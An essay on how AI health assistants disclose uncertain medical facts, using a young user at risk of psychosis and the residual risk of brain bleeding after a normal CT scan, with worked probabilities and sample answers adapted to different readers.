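Guessing who would be harmed by a fact works less well at scale. Suppose that one in every 1,000 anxious users would suffer serious harm from a particular fact, and that a developer builds a detector that identifies 90% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among a million anxious users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 49,950. If the assistant withheld the fact from everyone flagged, more than 98% of those denied it could have heard it safely. The GMC allows withholding only in very exceptional circumstances, but this policy would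 withhold the fact from about one anxious user in 20.

### A user in crisis

The hardest case for this conclusion is a user who may be in danger. Suppose a nineteen-year-old writes that a clinic has told him he is at risk of psychosis. He says he would rather be dead than lose his mind, and asks whether he will develop psychosis.

*A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* explains why even a clinician might hesitate to tell a patient about psychosis risk. Some people given this label would never develop psychosis, but it could still make them feel damaged or give up on their plans. The paper nevertheless advises clinicians to carefully restrict their use of therapeutic privilege, partly because they may know little about the patient's life and values. An AI assistant probably knows even less about these than a clinician does.

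The assistant should deal with his safety first. It can ask whether he is in immediate danger, tell him how to reach emergency help or a crisis line, and encourage him to contact someone who can be with him. If it postpones a long explanation of psychosis to do this, it should tell him so.

But he asked a question, so he should get a truthful answer. The assistant can tell him that some people labelled at risk of psychosis never develop it, and that it can't predict whether he will. That uncertainty is a reason for hope. The assistant can't truthfully promise that he will be fine, and if it did, he might stop believing it when it tells him to get help.

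If he then asks how to kill himself, the assistant should refuse openly and return to getting him help. This protective approach is right because instructions for suicide are not material information about his illness. The assistant should also hand the conversation to a trained person if the service has one. Refusing to discuss his diagnosis at all would be harder to defend, because it might leave him alone with the worst interpretation of it.

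A doctor who thought the patient had lost the capacity to decide could assess him and involve others. An assistant can't make that assessment reliably, and chatbots in the psychiatric triage study showed high confidence even when they underestimated emergencies. An assistant should therefore treat signs of danger as a reason to seek human help urgently, not as permission to deceive the patient.

### Would memory or a supervising doctor change this?

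Björk and Hirsch think withholding information may sometimes be justifiable when a doctor knows the patient well. Memory might seem to give an AI assistant the same permission, because a year of saved conversations might contain more about a user's job, family and fears than a doctor learns in two visits.

Their argument assumes that doctors can judge fairly well whether they really know someone. Nobody has shown that AI assistants can. Saved conversations may be out of date or include questions the user asked for a relative, and they leave out whatever she chose not to type.

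Memory is more useful for asking better questions. Björk and Hirsch suggest that a doctor might hold back difficult information until the patient's relatives are present. An assistant could do something similar with the user's agreement. It could ask, "You once told me you'd rather read test results with your sister. Would you like to wait for her?" The user then knows there is something to read and decides whether to wait.

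On Lange's account, memory also strengthens the developer's duties. He thinks a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information meets the conditions for a fiduciary relationship. It would be odd if the trust that created those duties also gave the assistant more freedom to keep things from the user.

Supervision by a clinician makes a bigger difference. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that regulations around the world require a licensed professional to remain responsible for safety-critical decisions about patients. If a psychiatrist has examined the nineteen-year-old and will see him on Thursday, she may be able to meet the AMA's conditions for delaying part of a conversation, and the clinic's assistant could then follow her plan.

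The psychiatrist would have to make that decision herself, for this patient in particular. If he asked the assistant about the delayed information, it should say that there is more to discuss and when his doctor will discuss it.

### What does a normal scan leave uncertain?

A common question shows how these rules work together. Three people each ask an assistant whether their normal CT scan rules out bleeding as the cause of their sudden, severe headache. One is a nurse, one is very frightened and one finds reading difficult.

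The bleeding that doctors worry about is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which occurs around the brain. *Diagnosis of subarachnoid haemorrhage* combined studies of how often CT scans detect it. Scans detected 94% of bleeds overall, and 99.5% when done within six hours of the first symptoms. The estimate for early scans came from only six studies, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 94.1%. The researchers rated 36 of the review's 63 studies as having a high risk of bias.

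Timing matters because blood becomes harder to see on a scan as it breaks down. *Subarachnoid hemorrhage in the emergency department* gives a more optimistic figure from the American Stroke Association, that scans detect about 100% of bleeds in the first three days and miss more over the following days. It also warns that radiologists have sometimes found bleeding on scans that someone else had read as normal. According to *Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache*, anaemia, a small bleed or a poor-quality image can also make a scan less reliable.

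These figures show how many bleeds a scan detects, but the patient wants to know how likely she is to have one after a normal scan. That also depends on how likely a bleed was beforehand. If *p* is the chance before the scan and *s* is the share of bleeds that scans detect, then:

Chance of a bleed after a normal scan = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

This assumes that scans never show a bleed that isn't there. With *p* at 10% and *s* at 99.5%, the chance is 0.0005 divided by 0.9005, or about 1 in 1,800. The table gives the results for other values:

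| Chance of a bleed before the scan | After a normal scan, if scans detect 99.5% | After a normal scan, if scans detect 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 540 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 150 |
| 20% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 70 |

It is also uncertain which row applies. *Evalution of patients with suspected subarachnoid haemorrhage and negative ct imaging* (Abu-Habsa, Hymers and colleagues, 2016) says that these bleeds cause 1–3% of the headaches seen in emergency departments, but that figure includes mild and gradual headaches. About 20% of the patients in the combined CT research had a bleed, which may be higher than in an ordinary emergency department. The 10% row uses an assumed rate between these two figures.

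*Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache* puts the remaining risk below 1% if a qualified radiologist reads the scan and the patient's neurological examination is normal. Most of the table is consistent with this estimate. But an assistant can't examine the patient, and may not know who read the scan or when the headache began.

Even a small risk can be material if the outcome is bad enough. Manella, Sivasankar and colleagues (2018) report in *A Web-based Decision Tool to Estimate Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Risk* that when doctors miss a bleed and the patient bleeds again, 70% die. The patient also has to decide whether to have a lumbar puncture, which can find some bleeds that a scan misses. Walton, Hodgson and colleagues (2022) describe doctors' management of these headaches as uncertain and inconsistent in *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department*, so a patient has good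 reason to ask what her own doctor recommends.

### Four answers

The first three answers below keep the remaining risk, and the fourth leaves it out:

| Written for | Answer |
|---|---|
| The nurse | "Not completely. A bleed is unlikely after a normal scan. CT within six hours of onset detects about 99.5% of subarachnoid bleeds (95% CI 94.1–100%), though many of the studies had a high risk of bias, and later scans can miss more. Ask the treating doctor whether you need a lumbar puncture. Call an ambulance if the headache worsens or suddenly returns, or if you become weak, drowsy or confused." |
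| The frightened patient | "A normal scan is good news, and it means a bleed is unlikely. It can't rule one out completely, especially if you had it more than six hours after the headache began. Ask the doctor who saw you whether you need another test. Call an ambulance if the headache gets worse or suddenly comes back, or if you feel weak, drowsy or confused. I can explain the figures if you'd like." |
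| The reader with low literacy | "Your scan was normal. A bleed in your head is not likely. But a scan can miss a bleed. This can happen more if you had the scan over 6 hours after the pain began. Ask your doctor, 'Do I need one more test?' Call an ambulance if the pain gets worse or comes back fast. Call if you feel weak, very sleepy or mixed up." |
| Someone the assistant only wants to reassure | "Good news! Your scan was normal, so there is no bleeding and you can stop worrying. Get some rest." |

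The assistant adapts only the presentation to each reader. The nurse gets numbers and technical terms, the frightened patient hears the good news first, and the third reader gets short sentences. All three learn that a bleed is unlikely but possible and that a late scan is less reliable. They also learn what to ask the doctor and when to call an ambulance.

The fourth answer adapts the claim. It would probably be right for most people, so the mistake is easy to miss. But someone whose headache returned that night would have less reason to call for help, and nobody would have told her to ask about another test.

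The assistant could also ask when the headache started and when the scan was. It should give the warning in the same message, because she may not reply. If it couldn't tell which of the three people was asking, it could give them all the plainest answer and offer the figures.

### Will honest answers fill hospitals?

A developer might object, with some reason, that these answers would send many healthy people back to hospital. Suppose 1,000 people had a 10% chance of a bleed before an early scan, their scans were normal, and all of them returned for a lumbar puncture. Doctors would expect to find fewer than one bleed if early scans detect 99.5% of bleeds, and six or seven if they detect only 94%. Many of the patients would have a needle in the back for nothing, and some would get a headache from it.

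*Diagnosis of subarachnoid haemorrhage* estimates that British doctors would miss 24 of about 4,800 bleeds a year if they stopped doing lumbar punctures after normal early scans. The plausible range is 0 to 278, so doctors can reasonably disagree about whether the extra test is worthwhile.

But the honest answers tell people to ask their doctor about another test and to call an ambulance if particular symptoms appear, rather than telling everyone to go back. Cox and colleagues found no significant increase in how much people wanted more tests, but their results don't rule out an average rise of up to 1.3 points out of 10, which could matter if millions of people got the same answer.

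Developers could measure this by comparing versions of an answer that state the same doubt but give different advice about when to return. If too many people still sought unnecessary care, the assistant could make its recommendation firmer where the evidence supports it, for example by saying, "Most people with a normal early scan and a normal examination don't need another test." The assistant should still mention that a scan can miss a bleed, just as Dr McLellan should have mentioned the risk while advising against a caesarean.

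### Do experts need different answers?

The other objection is that a single standard would serve experts badly. A nurse may find the plainest answer too vague to use and want to know how the researchers defined a normal scan or why they distrusted some of the studies.

The assistant can tell her all of this, because the standard sets only a minimum. The assistant doesn't need to check her qualifications, since nothing in the answer would be dangerous for somebody else to read. If she isn't a nurse, the worst likely result is that she finds the answer hard to follow and asks for a simpler one.

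The nurse's expertise is a poor reason to leave out the warning, because an assistant can't be sure what she knows about CT scans. She may work in a skin clinic, and she has just had a severe headache. Two sentences about when to call an ambulance will take her a few seconds to read.

An expert sometimes asks a different question from a patient. A nurse looking after a patient on a ward may need to know which findings to report and how urgently, while a patient at home needs to know when to call an ambulance. The assistant should give them different advice because they have different things to do. But if both ask whether a normal scan can miss a bleed, the assistant should tell them both that it can.
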